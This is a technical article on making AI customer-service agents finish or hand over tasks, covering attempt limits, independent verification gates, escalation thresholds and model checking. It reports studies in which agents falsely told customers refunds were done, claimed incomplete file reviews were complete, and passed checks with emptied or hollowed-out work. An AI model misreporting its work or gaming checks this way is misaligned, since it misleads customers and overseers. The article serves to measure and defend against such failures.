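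If the email step reopened only the payment, the two later rounds would contain six attempts each, bringing the total to 21. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the looser formula because an operator can calculate it from the declared limits without tracing which steps depend on which.

Two of the theorem's conditions matter on a refund desk. Every attempt and every check must return, which again requires timeouts. No step may be waiting for a person's approval, because a limit on attempts doesn't make a manager answer. The theorem therefore covers only the machine's part in finishing the task or handing it over.

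A run can end without achieving anything. One of the loops in the study used all its attempts every time because the agent program was returning empty output, and then stopped as the theorem predicts.

### Stopping when nothing changes

The same harness also stops a loop after $w$ attempts in a row without progress, a limit that usually takes effect sooner. The check that evaluates the work also determines what counts as progress. If the last progress came at attempt $j$ and the loop may make $m$ attempts, it ends after at most $\min(m, w + j)$. With $w = 3$ and $m = 10$, a loop that makes no progress ends after three attempts, and one that makes progress on its first four attempts and then stalls ends after seven. Bhardwaj and colleagues confirmed these numbers with a scripted worker, which tests the harness's counting but not any agent's ability.

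This limit suits work that advances in visible pieces, such as correcting a list of faulty records, much better than it suits a payment, which either goes through or fails. In the example where 10% of requests are impossible, a desk that gave up after three failures would hand over 56% of all requests, most of which would have succeeded with more attempts.

### Keeping time for a written handoff

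When a limit ends the agent's work, the harness has to put the request in the staff queue, and the employee who takes it needs to know what the agent has already tried. An agent cut off during a tool call can't write this down. Giving it an extra turn after the deadline would help the employee, but then the deadline would no longer be the real limit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve $r$ seconds of the total limit of $W$ seconds for writing the handoff note, where $r$ must be less than half of $W$. With $W = 600$ and $r = 60$, the agent stops working after 540 seconds and has up to 60 seconds to write its note. The total is still $W$, so every bound they proved for $W$ still holds.

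The note also helps a later run continue the task. Without it, each run starts from the beginning, and a task that needs more time than one run allows will never finish. But reserving time to write the note doesn't guarantee a useful one. If the writing turn hangs or fails, the run ends in the same state without a note, so the harness should add its own record of tool calls to the case file. An emergency stop also leaves no note from the agent, because it takes effect immediately.

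The 600-second limit covers only the agent's work, so a run can last longer. The harness never interrupts a check, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. If the work limit is $W$ seconds and a check can take up to $G$ seconds, the whole run can take $W + G$ seconds. In the published software, $G$ equals $W$ by default, so a run with a ten-minute limit can take 20 minutes. A shop that promises its customers a deadline has to allow for this longer time plus the wait in the staff queue.

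### How often limits are missing

Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 repositories and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 repositories (0.7%). The share is small partly because popular agent frameworks have default limits, which the study's analyser, IAL-Scan, counts as effective if they cover the loop.

To find the loops, IAL-Scan builds a graph of how models, tools and agents can trigger one another, including links that a framework creates implicitly. It searches for cycles that keep making costly calls or keep lengthening the history, and checks whether a limit applies to the *whole* cycle. A limit of ten turns on one agent is not enough if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.

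Of the 68 confirmed loops, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns. In one assistant published by NVIDIA, the harness responds to an empty reply by adding the instruction "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again. It repeats this for as long as the model returns empty replies.

These repositories contain more such loops than IAL-Scan found. Hou and colleagues found seven more by checking the results of two simpler searches. IAL-Scan also reads only Python code, models only eight frameworks, and uses a language model to filter its candidates. In two repeat runs, the filter kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

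Liu looked for missing limits in 835 configuration files from GitHub. Of these, 483 gave the agent no tool for declaring that it had finished. Among those 483, 300 relied on the framework to end the run, 95 had only a cap, and 88 had no way of stopping that the analysis could find. The 88 files are 10.5% of the total, far above the 0.7% in the other study. However, some of these agents may have a limit in their program code instead.

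The same caution applies to the paper's figure that 94.1% of the configurations are "structurally incomplete". Liu checked 50 of the reported errors by hand and found that 27 were real. In the other 23, code or environment settings supplied the missing part. An analysis that also included the Python code removed 22 of those 23 false alarms. An operator can also test the running system by replacing the model with a stub that always returns another tool call and checking whether the harness ever stops it.

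## Whether a task reported as done is done

In the refund desk's table of states, *done* means that the customer has the money. But a program that tests G (request → F done) on a log has no access to the customer's bank account. It reads a value set by software, and in many agent frameworks the agent supplies that value. In those frameworks, an agent that immediately answers every request with "your refund has been processed" satisfies the formula sooner than an agent that does the work.

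Some real designs come close to this. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined four agent designs on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Two of them write "success" to a database when they finish, whatever the outcome. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026, whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration". The harness checks who is declaring the task complete, but a claim from the right party can still be false.

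The operator needs to separate the report from the fact:

- G (request → F (reported done or refused or accepted by a person))
- G (reported done → paid)

The second formula is a safety property, so a log of both the reports and the actual payments can show a violation. The hard part is confirming "paid" without relying on the agent's own report.

### How often agents report work they have not done

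Advani studied 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, which compares the final state of a database with the correct one. In 616 runs (6%), the agent failed but told the simulated customer that it had succeeded, for example that it had issued a refund that wasn't recorded in the database. Such runs made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks.

False claims of completion were only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer can check the result independently, which may discourage or expose such claims, but Advani cautions that the telecom tasks may differ in other ways. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, and a manual check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

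The models in that study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer current. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them newer, on reviewing files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. The files always fitted into the model's context, and a file counted as read if the model had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews with either problem ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

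Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that had opened every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that somebody still had to look at the rest. When the researchers required agents to delegate to subagents, more reviews covered every file, but most of the incomplete ones were still misleading. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates should not be applied to a refund desk.

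The problem persists in the models announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). According to Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex*, OpenAI describes two tests in which the models more often failed to report an obstacle, such as a missing file they were supposed to edit. OpenAI reports that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, reduced these omissions. On most alignment tests, the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

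Such instructions are worth adding, but they rely on the honesty of the same agent whose reports are in doubt. The harness often has better evidence. If a tool call failed because a file was missing, the harness has the error message and can attach it to the report, whatever the agent writes.

### A gate the agent cannot write to

Bhardwaj and colleagues take the decision away from the agent and give it to a gate, a separate program that examines the work and returns a verdict. The agent cannot change the gate's code or reference data, and the gate never sees the agent's account of what it did. A validation step in the same codebase as the work does not qualify if the agent can edit it. Each attempt proceeds as follows:

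1. The agent works on the files it is allowed to change.
2. The harness checks the protected files and stops the run if any of them has changed.
3. The gate examines the work and returns *pass*, *reject* or *unable to judge*.
4. The harness adds the verdict to a permanent log.
5. A pass makes the step done. A rejection leads to another attempt if the budget allows, and "unable to judge" ends the step with an error.

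On the refund desk, the gate could look up the payment under its idempotency key and compare the amount and the recipient with the order. The agent may request payments, but it must not be able to edit the payment service's records.

"Unable to judge" is for problems that the agent cannot fix, such as an unreadable reference file. If the agent's own file is empty or malformed, the gate should reject it so that the agent can try again. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that 24 of their own checking programs returned "unable to judge" in such cases, which ended runs that might have succeeded on another attempt. The mistake also distorted their measurements. In one test of 233 altered pieces of work, 84 received no verdict and were left out of the count, and the error rate for the rest looked perfect.

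Their soundness theorem states that if a run ends in DONE, the log contains a pass verdict for every step. The proof traces the code to show that a step can become done at only one point, which the harness reaches only after logging a pass verdict for that step. Reaching that point does not depend on the agent's claim to have finished.

The theorem defines a run as done only if every step is done, but the scheduler printed in the paper also returns "done" when some steps were skipped because their conditions did not apply. A skipped step has no verdict, so an auditor should expect verdicts only for the steps that ran.

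Anyone who has the run's files can check the verdicts later. Each log entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint, of the entry before it, so a change to an earlier entry is detectable unless the forger also rewrites every entry after it. No later entry contains the hash of the last one, which holds the final verdict, so somebody has to keep that hash elsewhere. The paper's theorem about these hashes was correct, but the software did not write them for four releases.

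In the notation used here, the soundness theorem gives G (done → a gate passed it). The shop wants G (done → paid), which also requires the gate to be right. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since it would hold even for a gate that passes everything. A separate gate can also make the same mistakes as the agent. If the same model wrote the gate and does the work, both may overlook the same case, such as an order paid partly with a gift card.

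### Two ways to pass bad work

In one of the catalogue's tasks, an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because debits and credits would both be zero and no transaction would lack a category. The prompt prohibited deletions, but the gate didn't check for them.

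Bhardwaj and colleagues call this fault vacuity, as in a formula that holds only because its trigger never occurs. A vacuous gate passes when the thing it should check is missing. The remedy is to check first that the thing exists, so the repaired gate has a list of the original transactions and rejects the work if any are missing. On the refund desk, "no open request is unpaid" would have the same fault if the agent could delete requests.

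A gate can also find no problems because of how it searches. One gate meant to catch invented legal citations built its search pattern from a list of known law reports. It never examined citations to reports missing from the list, so it passed documents containing invented citations.

The other fault is self-attestation, in which the thing being checked supplies the answer. The harness requires every pass verdict to include a reason, and it tested for blank reasons by calling the text's own function for removing spaces. A gate could return an empty text whose function had been modified to return "looks-fine", and the harness accepted it. The equivalent mistake on the refund desk would be a gate that reads "refund status: paid" from a field the agent fills in.

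The gate has to get the field's value from a source that the agent does not control, such as the payment service. Checking that the field exists would not help, because it does. Two commercial coding agents audited Bhardwaj and colleagues' own software and found three cases of self-attestation. The team's usual tests could not have produced such cases, because they alter the work, and the faults were in the code around it.

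### Measuring the gates

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their gates by altering finished work that a gate had accepted and running the gate again. They decided in advance whether each alteration ruined the work or left it sound. Code with no access to the gates made most of the ruinous alterations, which were mechanical changes such as emptying a file or replacing its contents with filler. Five agent programs made the rest. They were given the purpose of each task but not its gate, and had to satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its intent.

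These tests revealed 47 faults in gates that had already passed review and shipped. The paper's abstract refers to a catalogue of 69 task loops, but the corpus measured contained 57 of them. The count breaks down as follows:

| Fault | Number |
|---|---|
| accepted ruined work | 20 |
| still accepted ruined work after a partial fix | 14 |
| reported a rejection as "unable to judge" | 11 |
| rejected sound work | 2 |

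Some entries describe gates that had already been partly fixed, so 47 is better read as a count of faults than of different gates. Bhardwaj and colleagues classify all 47 as vacuity, but vacuity does not explain why two gates rejected sound work.

After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 ruined pieces of work, 171 altered mechanically and 38 by agents. They also rejected none of 62 pieces with harmless changes, so strictness alone does not explain the result. If the 209 were a random sample of bad work, the true rate of false acceptance would probably be below 1.8%. But the same alterations had guided the repairs, so the result mainly shows that those alterations no longer expose faults in the gates.

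Bhardwaj and colleagues demonstrated this by testing the unchanged gates on a new kind of alteration, which keeps the structure of the work but removes its content. An example is a data processing agreement with every clause heading and no text underneath. The gates accepted 21 of 67 such alterations. The researchers reviewed all 21 and found that seven were mislabelled. For instance, one requirement prohibits fixed delays in test code, and test code with its contents removed has no delays, so it still meets the requirement. Excluding those seven, the gates accepted 14 of 60, or 23.3%.

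Three of the 14 came from gates with a fault that the researchers had already repaired in a similar gate. The alterations are not a sample of the mistakes agents actually make, so neither zero nor 23.3% is a forecast for an agent at work. A shop can get a more relevant figure by testing its gate on plausible bad refunds, such as the right amount sent to the wrong customer or a payment that is still pending. It should keep adding new kinds of mistake, since a gate repaired until it passes a fixed test will always do well on that test.

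### Retries give a gate more chances to be wrong

Suppose a gate accepts 2% of wrong attempts, and an agent makes nine attempts at a refund that cannot succeed. If the gate's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one attempt is

$$1-(1-0.02)^9 \approx 17\%.$$

With 20 attempts, it is 33%. Raising the limit on attempts reduces handoffs, as in the previous section, but some of the impossible requests that no longer reach staff will have been falsely reported as done.

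The errors are unlikely to be independent. A gate that follows fixed rules gives the same verdict on the same work, so an agent gains nothing by submitting the same wrong answer nine times. An agent that changes its answer after each rejection may get bad work through more often than chance would predict, because the rejections reveal what the gate checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring whether the error rate rises with the number of attempts, but have not yet done so.

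Most requests are possible, and for those the agent may get the refund right before the gate makes a mistake. If each attempt is right with probability 0.2 and the gate accepts all correct work, the share of "done" reports that are false is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.02} \approx 7\%.$$

Advani's results suggest that a shop should be cautious about trying to reduce this share by having a language model also judge the work. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read transcripts and tried to tell false successes from real ones. Advani scored them by how often they would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing gives 50%. The best result was 64%, and giving the judges the full task specification did not improve it. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 83%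 on new tasks, but when it flagged a tenth of all runs, half of the flags were false alarms. It could help staff choose which runs to inspect, but it is too inaccurate to accept or reject runs on its own.

Newer judges may do better, especially if they can query the database themselves. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a model judge only alongside a fixed gate, and work must pass both. They prove that adding the judge, however poor it is, cannot increase the rate at which wrong work is accepted, though it can increase the rate at which correct work is rejected.

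That proof applies to a fixed set of work, but on the refund desk a rejection leads to another attempt. Suppose the judge catches no wrong refunds and rejects half of the correct ones. The chance that an attempt is correct and accepted falls from 0.2 to 0.1, while the chance that it is wrong and accepted stays at 0.016. The share of false "done" reports rises from 7% to 14%, even though the judge lets through nothing that the gate alone would have stopped.

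## Whether agents recognise when to hand over

A gate can reject wrong work, but it cannot determine whether further attempts are pointless. An operator might therefore add the rule G (stuck → F handed over), where *stuck* means that the agent would not settle the request correctly by itself. That is a prediction about the rest of the run, so the harness cannot observe it, and it is not one of the refund desk's seven states. The designer has to replace *stuck* with a trigger that software can detect.

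| Trigger | Example | What a proof can cover | What the operator must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fixed event | ten attempts have failed, or the payment service has refused the call | every such event puts the case in the staff queue | how many stuck requests never cause the event |
| a rule in the policy | "transfer requests outside the policy" | every case that meets the condition enters the queue, if ordinary code can test the condition | how often the model applies the rule correctly, if only a model can test it |
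| the agent's own judgement | the agent doubts its answer and calls the escalate tool | the tool works whenever the agent calls it | how often the agent calls it when it should, and when it should not |

Fixed events are the easiest to verify, because the harness counts the attempts and receives the error messages itself. But they may occur late, and they never occur if an agent pays the wrong customer on its first attempt and reports success, though a gate might catch that mistake.

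Policy rules differ in whether a model has to interpret them. The harness can enforce "refunds over €200 need an employee" by comparing two numbers, so enforcement of this rule is as provable as enforcement of a limit on attempts. In *τ-bench*, the agent must transfer a customer whose request is outside what the agent can do, and a model has to interpret that rule.

Recall and precision measure how well an agent judges when to hand over. Recall is the share of necessary handoffs that the agent makes, and precision is the share of its handoffs that were necessary. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports over 90% for both in an agent with the narrow job of questioning customers and routing their cases. At 90% recall, an agent still fails to hand over ten of every 100 requests that need a person. A limit on attempts, added as a backup, catches any of those ten in which the agent keeps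 failing visibly.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose the agent has decided what to do and its decision is right with probability $p$. Asking an employee costs $c_a$, and a wrong decision costs $c_e$. Acting alone then costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average, so the agent should hand over when

$$c_a < (1-p)\,c_e, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_e}.$$

If an employee's time costs €5 and a wrong refund costs €20, the ratio is 4 and the threshold is 75%. At $p$ = 90%, acting costs €2 on average, so the agent should act. At 60%, it costs €8, so the agent should ask. If a wrong refund cost €100, the threshold would be 95%.

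DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimises the expected cost if the agent's estimate of $p$ is accurate. An agent that overestimates $p$ by ten points acts whenever the true $p$ is at least 65%. When the true $p$ is 65%, acting costs €7 on average, €2 more than asking.

The formula assumes that the employee is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a version for a helper who is right with probability $q$, with a threshold of $q - c_a/c_e$. If the employee is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 70%. A long staff queue also lowers it, because each new case delays others, which raises $c_a$.

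### Eight models and their thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models behave like this. They used records of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. As a side check, they also used a fifth dataset of moral dilemmas for driverless cars, where the models escalated at least 68% of cases.

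The model first predicted the human decision, then received its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. In most conditions, the prompt also included an accuracy signal, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. By varying this figure, the researchers could find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

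| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the line fitted to the model's choices stays above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. This prompt did not state any costs, so none of these values is wrong in itself, but a shop with a cost ratio of 4 would get too few handoffs from the first two models and too many from the other six. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

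The researchers then removed the accuracy signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 model-condition combinations. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true average accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

Telling a model the cost ratio helped, mostly when the model was also allowed to reason. The table shows how often two models made the cheaper choice at a cost ratio of 4, with the accuracy signal present.

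| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| no costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in 100% of cases, including on film data it had not seen in training, except for a single error at an exact tie under one rewording of the costs.

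Without the accuracy signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates the model's ability, because at a ratio of 50 almost any estimate leads to the right choice. At a ratio of 4, it scored between 48% and 68%, where guessing would give about 50%. Training had taught it the cost rule, which the harness could have computed anyway. The unsolved problem is getting a reliable figure for the agent's own accuracy on the current request, which a refund agent rarely has.

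The test included none of the strongest models of late 2026, and every choice was between two options. Its thresholds therefore can't be applied to current agents, though an operator could use the same method to measure a current agent's threshold.

### Tasks that require a question

Agents more often lack a fact than a probability. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, took 300 programming and database tasks that good models could solve and added three to five obstacles to each. Some are missing values, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. Others are ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The agent cannot find or guess the answers, and it must resolve every obstacle to pass.

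The agent can call a tool named ask_human. Another language model then compares the question with a list of the task's obstacles. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Most obstacles become visible only during the work. The share of obstacles Claude Opus 4.6 asked about fell from 61% to 11% when it had only the task description and no access to the database.

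The score for asking, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target an obstacle) and recall (the share of obstacles that the agent resolves by asking):

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that resolves four of five obstacles with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. The next table shows each model's Ask-F1 and the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three tries.

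| Model | Database: all facts given | Database: had to ask | Software: all facts given | Software: had to ask | Ask-F1, database / software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 22.3% / 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 32.1% / 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 44.5% / 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 57.5% / 29.9% |

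The models failed in different ways. The average task had nearly four obstacles, but the two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so a model can recognise the trigger and still not act on it.

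These scores are out of date. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the top models in early December 2026 were Muse Wonder 1.0 with about 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%, while GPT-6 Astra had 65%. The scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in three tries, across both kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 now has 38%, up from 24% in the paper, so part of the rise may come from changes in the testing. But most of the improvement must be real, since the best of the ten models in the paper, GPT-5.5, solved only 29%.

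Even a perfect score would not fully show how well an agent would work at a refund desk. Every task in the benchmark requires the agent to ask questions, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it recognises when none are needed. The simulated person also answers immediately and never makes a mistake, and the agent keeps the task throughout.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received 0.3 points for each question that addressed an obstacle, lost 0.1 for each that did not, and got a bonus at the end for the share of obstacles it had found. Both its questions and its success rate improved, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. Leaving the bonus aside, a question raises the expected reward only if its chance of addressing an obstacle is above 25%, since $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.1 \times 0.75$, and a shop with busy staff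 would want a higher threshold.

### What a written rule changes

Operators who can't retrain a model can still instruct it to ask when it is unsure. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HiL-Dynamics* with commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks. With detailed instructions and an extra tool for asking, the share of tasks solved by OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15%.

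The wording that worked also differed between agents. Telling Codex that it must ask or fail the task raised its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per run. Claude Code benefited more when the researchers deleted an exception that let it skip a question if the code seemed to contain the answer. Some instructions that helped one agent made another worse. A shop that changes its model or harness therefore has to test its policy rules again, even if the policy text stays the same.

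### Asking now or gathering more evidence

The cost rule above applies to an agent that has finished thinking. Earlier in the run, the agent can also continue for another step and see whether the answer looks better. Shaikh treats this choice as an optimal-stopping problem, a standard problem of deciding when to stop collecting evidence and act.

Let $b$ be the current probability that the agent's finished answer will be right, $k$ the cost of another step and $H = c_a + (1-q)\,c_e$ the expected cost of handing over. At the last step $T$, the lowest achievable cost is

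$$V_T(b) = \min\{H,\ (1-b)\,c_e\},$$

and at each earlier step $t$ it is

$$V_t(b) = \min\{H,\ k + E[V_{t+1}(b')]\},$$

where $b'$ is the probability after the next step. A computer can solve this backwards from the last step. Under Shaikh's assumptions, the result is a threshold for each step, below which the agent should hand over.

In a simulation with 40 steps, $q = 0.9$, $c_a = 0.15$, $c_e = 1$ and $k = 0.002$, the final threshold is 0.9 − 0.15 = 75%, while the earlier thresholds are only 2% to 8%. The total penalty for handing over is 0.25, compared with 0.002 for another step, so the agent should hand over early only when failure is almost certain. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right. A simpler rule that compared handing over with finishing, and ignored the value of further evidence, handed over 68% and got 93.4% right. If the penalty for a step were larger than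 the penalty for a handoff, the best policy would be to hand over immediately.

The estimates matter more than the exact thresholds. Shaikh proves that, at the point where acting and asking cost the same, errors in $b$ raise the cost by at most $c_e$ times their average size. If a mistake costs €20 and the estimates are off by ten percentage points on average, the errors add at most €2 per request. In the simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing answers look like successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for less help because those failures looked safe.

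Shaikh's agent hands over to a stronger model, not to a person. In a small test on 257 programming tasks, the smaller model alone solved 62.3% and the larger one alone solved 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. The test did not use the step-by-step thresholds. Treating $q$ as fixed is also optimistic. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) found that a stronger coding model recovered less than half of the quality gap when it took over mid-task with a weaker model's full history.

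A person answers more slowly than a model, which changes the best time to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that each lack one fact and can all ask the same person. An agent can search old records, ask, or do work that doesn't depend on the fact. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, as with the impossible refunds earlier. Once the other work is done, two thresholds on the number of failed searches determine whether the agent should search again or ask.

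An agent with other work left can be better off asking sooner, because it can work while it waits for an answer. It can also withdraw the question if a search succeeds first. With several agents, the best order for answering questions depends on all of them together. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules. In the model, the person's answers are always correct and the agent knows the chance of finding the fact in the records.

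### A guarantee for the error rate

The operator can also have a separate program, rather than the agent, decide when to ask for help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores each case by how likely help is to improve the result. It requests help whenever the score exceeds a threshold. It also requests help in a small random share of the other cases, because otherwise it couldn't learn whether any of them needed it. After each request, it adjusts the threshold according to whether the help made a difference.

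They prove that, among cases where help would have improved the result, the share in which the agent acts alone stays below a chosen target plus a margin. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent or the requests, and it holds even if the scores are poor, though poor scores make the agent ask for help more often.

With 10% random requests and 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of roughly 20 percentage points after 10,000 cases in which help would have mattered, and 6 points after 100,000. In experiments, the observed error settled near the target much faster than this. At the same error rate, the best versions asked for help less often than the models did when deciding for themselves, although the three models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, are old. The guarantee covers a long series of requests, so an individual customer has no guarantee that the agent will hand over when it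 should.

### Requests for help in practice

Evidence from deployed agents shows how often they ask for clarification, but rarely whether they should have. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

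Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops were requests for missing credentials or access, which a harness could detect as fixed events. Of the users' interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some of those interruptions may have come when the agent should have asked. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

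*Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people who had worked with agents to recall the most serious difficulty in each task. Of the 588 difficulties, 76.0% were overcome with human intervention and 23.0% by the agent alone. These figures depend on memory and do not separate help the agent requested from help people offered unasked. People mostly helped by providing context, clearer requirements, a diagnosis or a change of method. They took over the work in only 0.7% of cases.

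A requirement that covers only full handoffs would therefore miss most of the points where an agent depends on a person. The refund desk also needs G (question → F (answered or accepted by a person or fallback)), so that a request cannot wait forever for a reply to "which of the two items?".

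## Checking a design before it runs

Operators can measure whether a language model asks for help at the right moment, but they can't prove in advance that it will. The harness around the model has fixed rules and few states, so operators can check before launch whether it allows a run to go on forever.

Testing cannot settle whether an agent will always eventually finish its task or hand it to a person, because no test lasts forever. A model checker instead examines every state the design can reach. If there are finitely many states, an infinite run must return to one it has already visited. So if some run never reaches either outcome, there is a path from the start into a cycle that avoids both. The checker searches for such cycles and tests whether the fairness assumptions allow them.

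### A cycle in the refund desk

When the checker tests the seven-state refund desk against the requirement G (received → F (done or refused or accepted)), it treats the language model's next step as a free choice. In *working*, the model may call a tool, settle the request or queue it for staff, and the checker checks every option.

1. It removes *done*, *refused* and *accepted by staff*, because a run that breaks the promise never visits them after the request.
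2. It looks for cycles among the four remaining states, including those in which the request simply stays where it is.
3. It discards the cycles that the fairness assumptions exclude. Weak fairness excludes a cycle if some step is possible at every point of it but never happens.

Suppose the harness has timeouts for model calls and tool calls, and both the scheduler and the harness are weakly fair.

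| Cycle | What happens | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| *received* forever | nobody starts the agent | fairness of the scheduler |
| *working* forever | the model never replies | the timeout on model calls |
| *waiting* forever | the tool never replies | the timeout on tool calls |
| *queued* forever | no employee takes the case | nothing so far |
| *working, waiting, working, waiting* … | the model keeps calling tools | nothing |

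Only an assumption of strong fairness for the choice "finish" would exclude the last cycle, and nothing about a language model justifies that assumption. Without it, the checker reports the run *received, working, waiting, working* … as a counterexample because the design permits it, even though the actual model might never behave this way.

### Adding a limit

Now suppose the harness allows three tool calls per request. The number of calls left becomes part of the state:

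working (3) → waiting (2) → working (2) → waiting (1) → working (1) → waiting (0) → working (0)

From any *working* state, the request can also become done, refused or queued. If the model outputs another tool call in *working (0)*, the harness puts the request in the staff queue.

The design now has 12 states. No arrow leads back to a higher number, so the only remaining cycles are those where the request stays where it is. The checker still reports that a request can stay *queued* forever, which is correct because the shop may have no staff. Once the operator adds the assumption that staff eventually take any case that stays in the queue, the requirement holds whatever the model chooses, because the checker considered every choice.

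A small change can bring a cycle back. Suppose a reminder from the customer returns a queued case to *received* and allows the agent three more tool calls. The agent uses them up, the case goes back to the queue, and another reminder arrives before anyone takes it. The assumption about staff does not rule out this cycle, because the case never stays in the queue. The shop could fix this by leaving the case in the queue when a reminder arrives.

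The method's main weakness is the number of states it has to check. Ten simultaneous requests with 12 states each have 12¹⁰ combinations, about 62 billion. Engineers therefore often check only a few requests and a low limit, and the result may not hold for larger numbers.

### Why an open path to a person is not enough

Several tools built for agents check weaker properties. *Agentproof* describes a program that extracts the graph of steps from workflows written in four common agent frameworks and runs six checks on it. Three check that every exit is reachable from the start, that every reachable step has some path to an exit, and that no step except an exit is a dead end. A fourth requires at least one human step, with an optional stricter version in which every path to a sensitive tool must pass through a person. The other two check how the workflow labels its branches and tools.

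The refund desk without a limit passes the three checks on endings and has a human step. It also has no deadlock, because something can always happen next. Yet in the run that alternates between *working* and *waiting*, the desk never hands the case to anyone. While the request is unsettled, the checks establish at most AG EF accepted, meaning that acceptance always remains possible. They do catch cycles with no way out, such as the one in a brainstorming workflow in the test set whose agents take turns forever.

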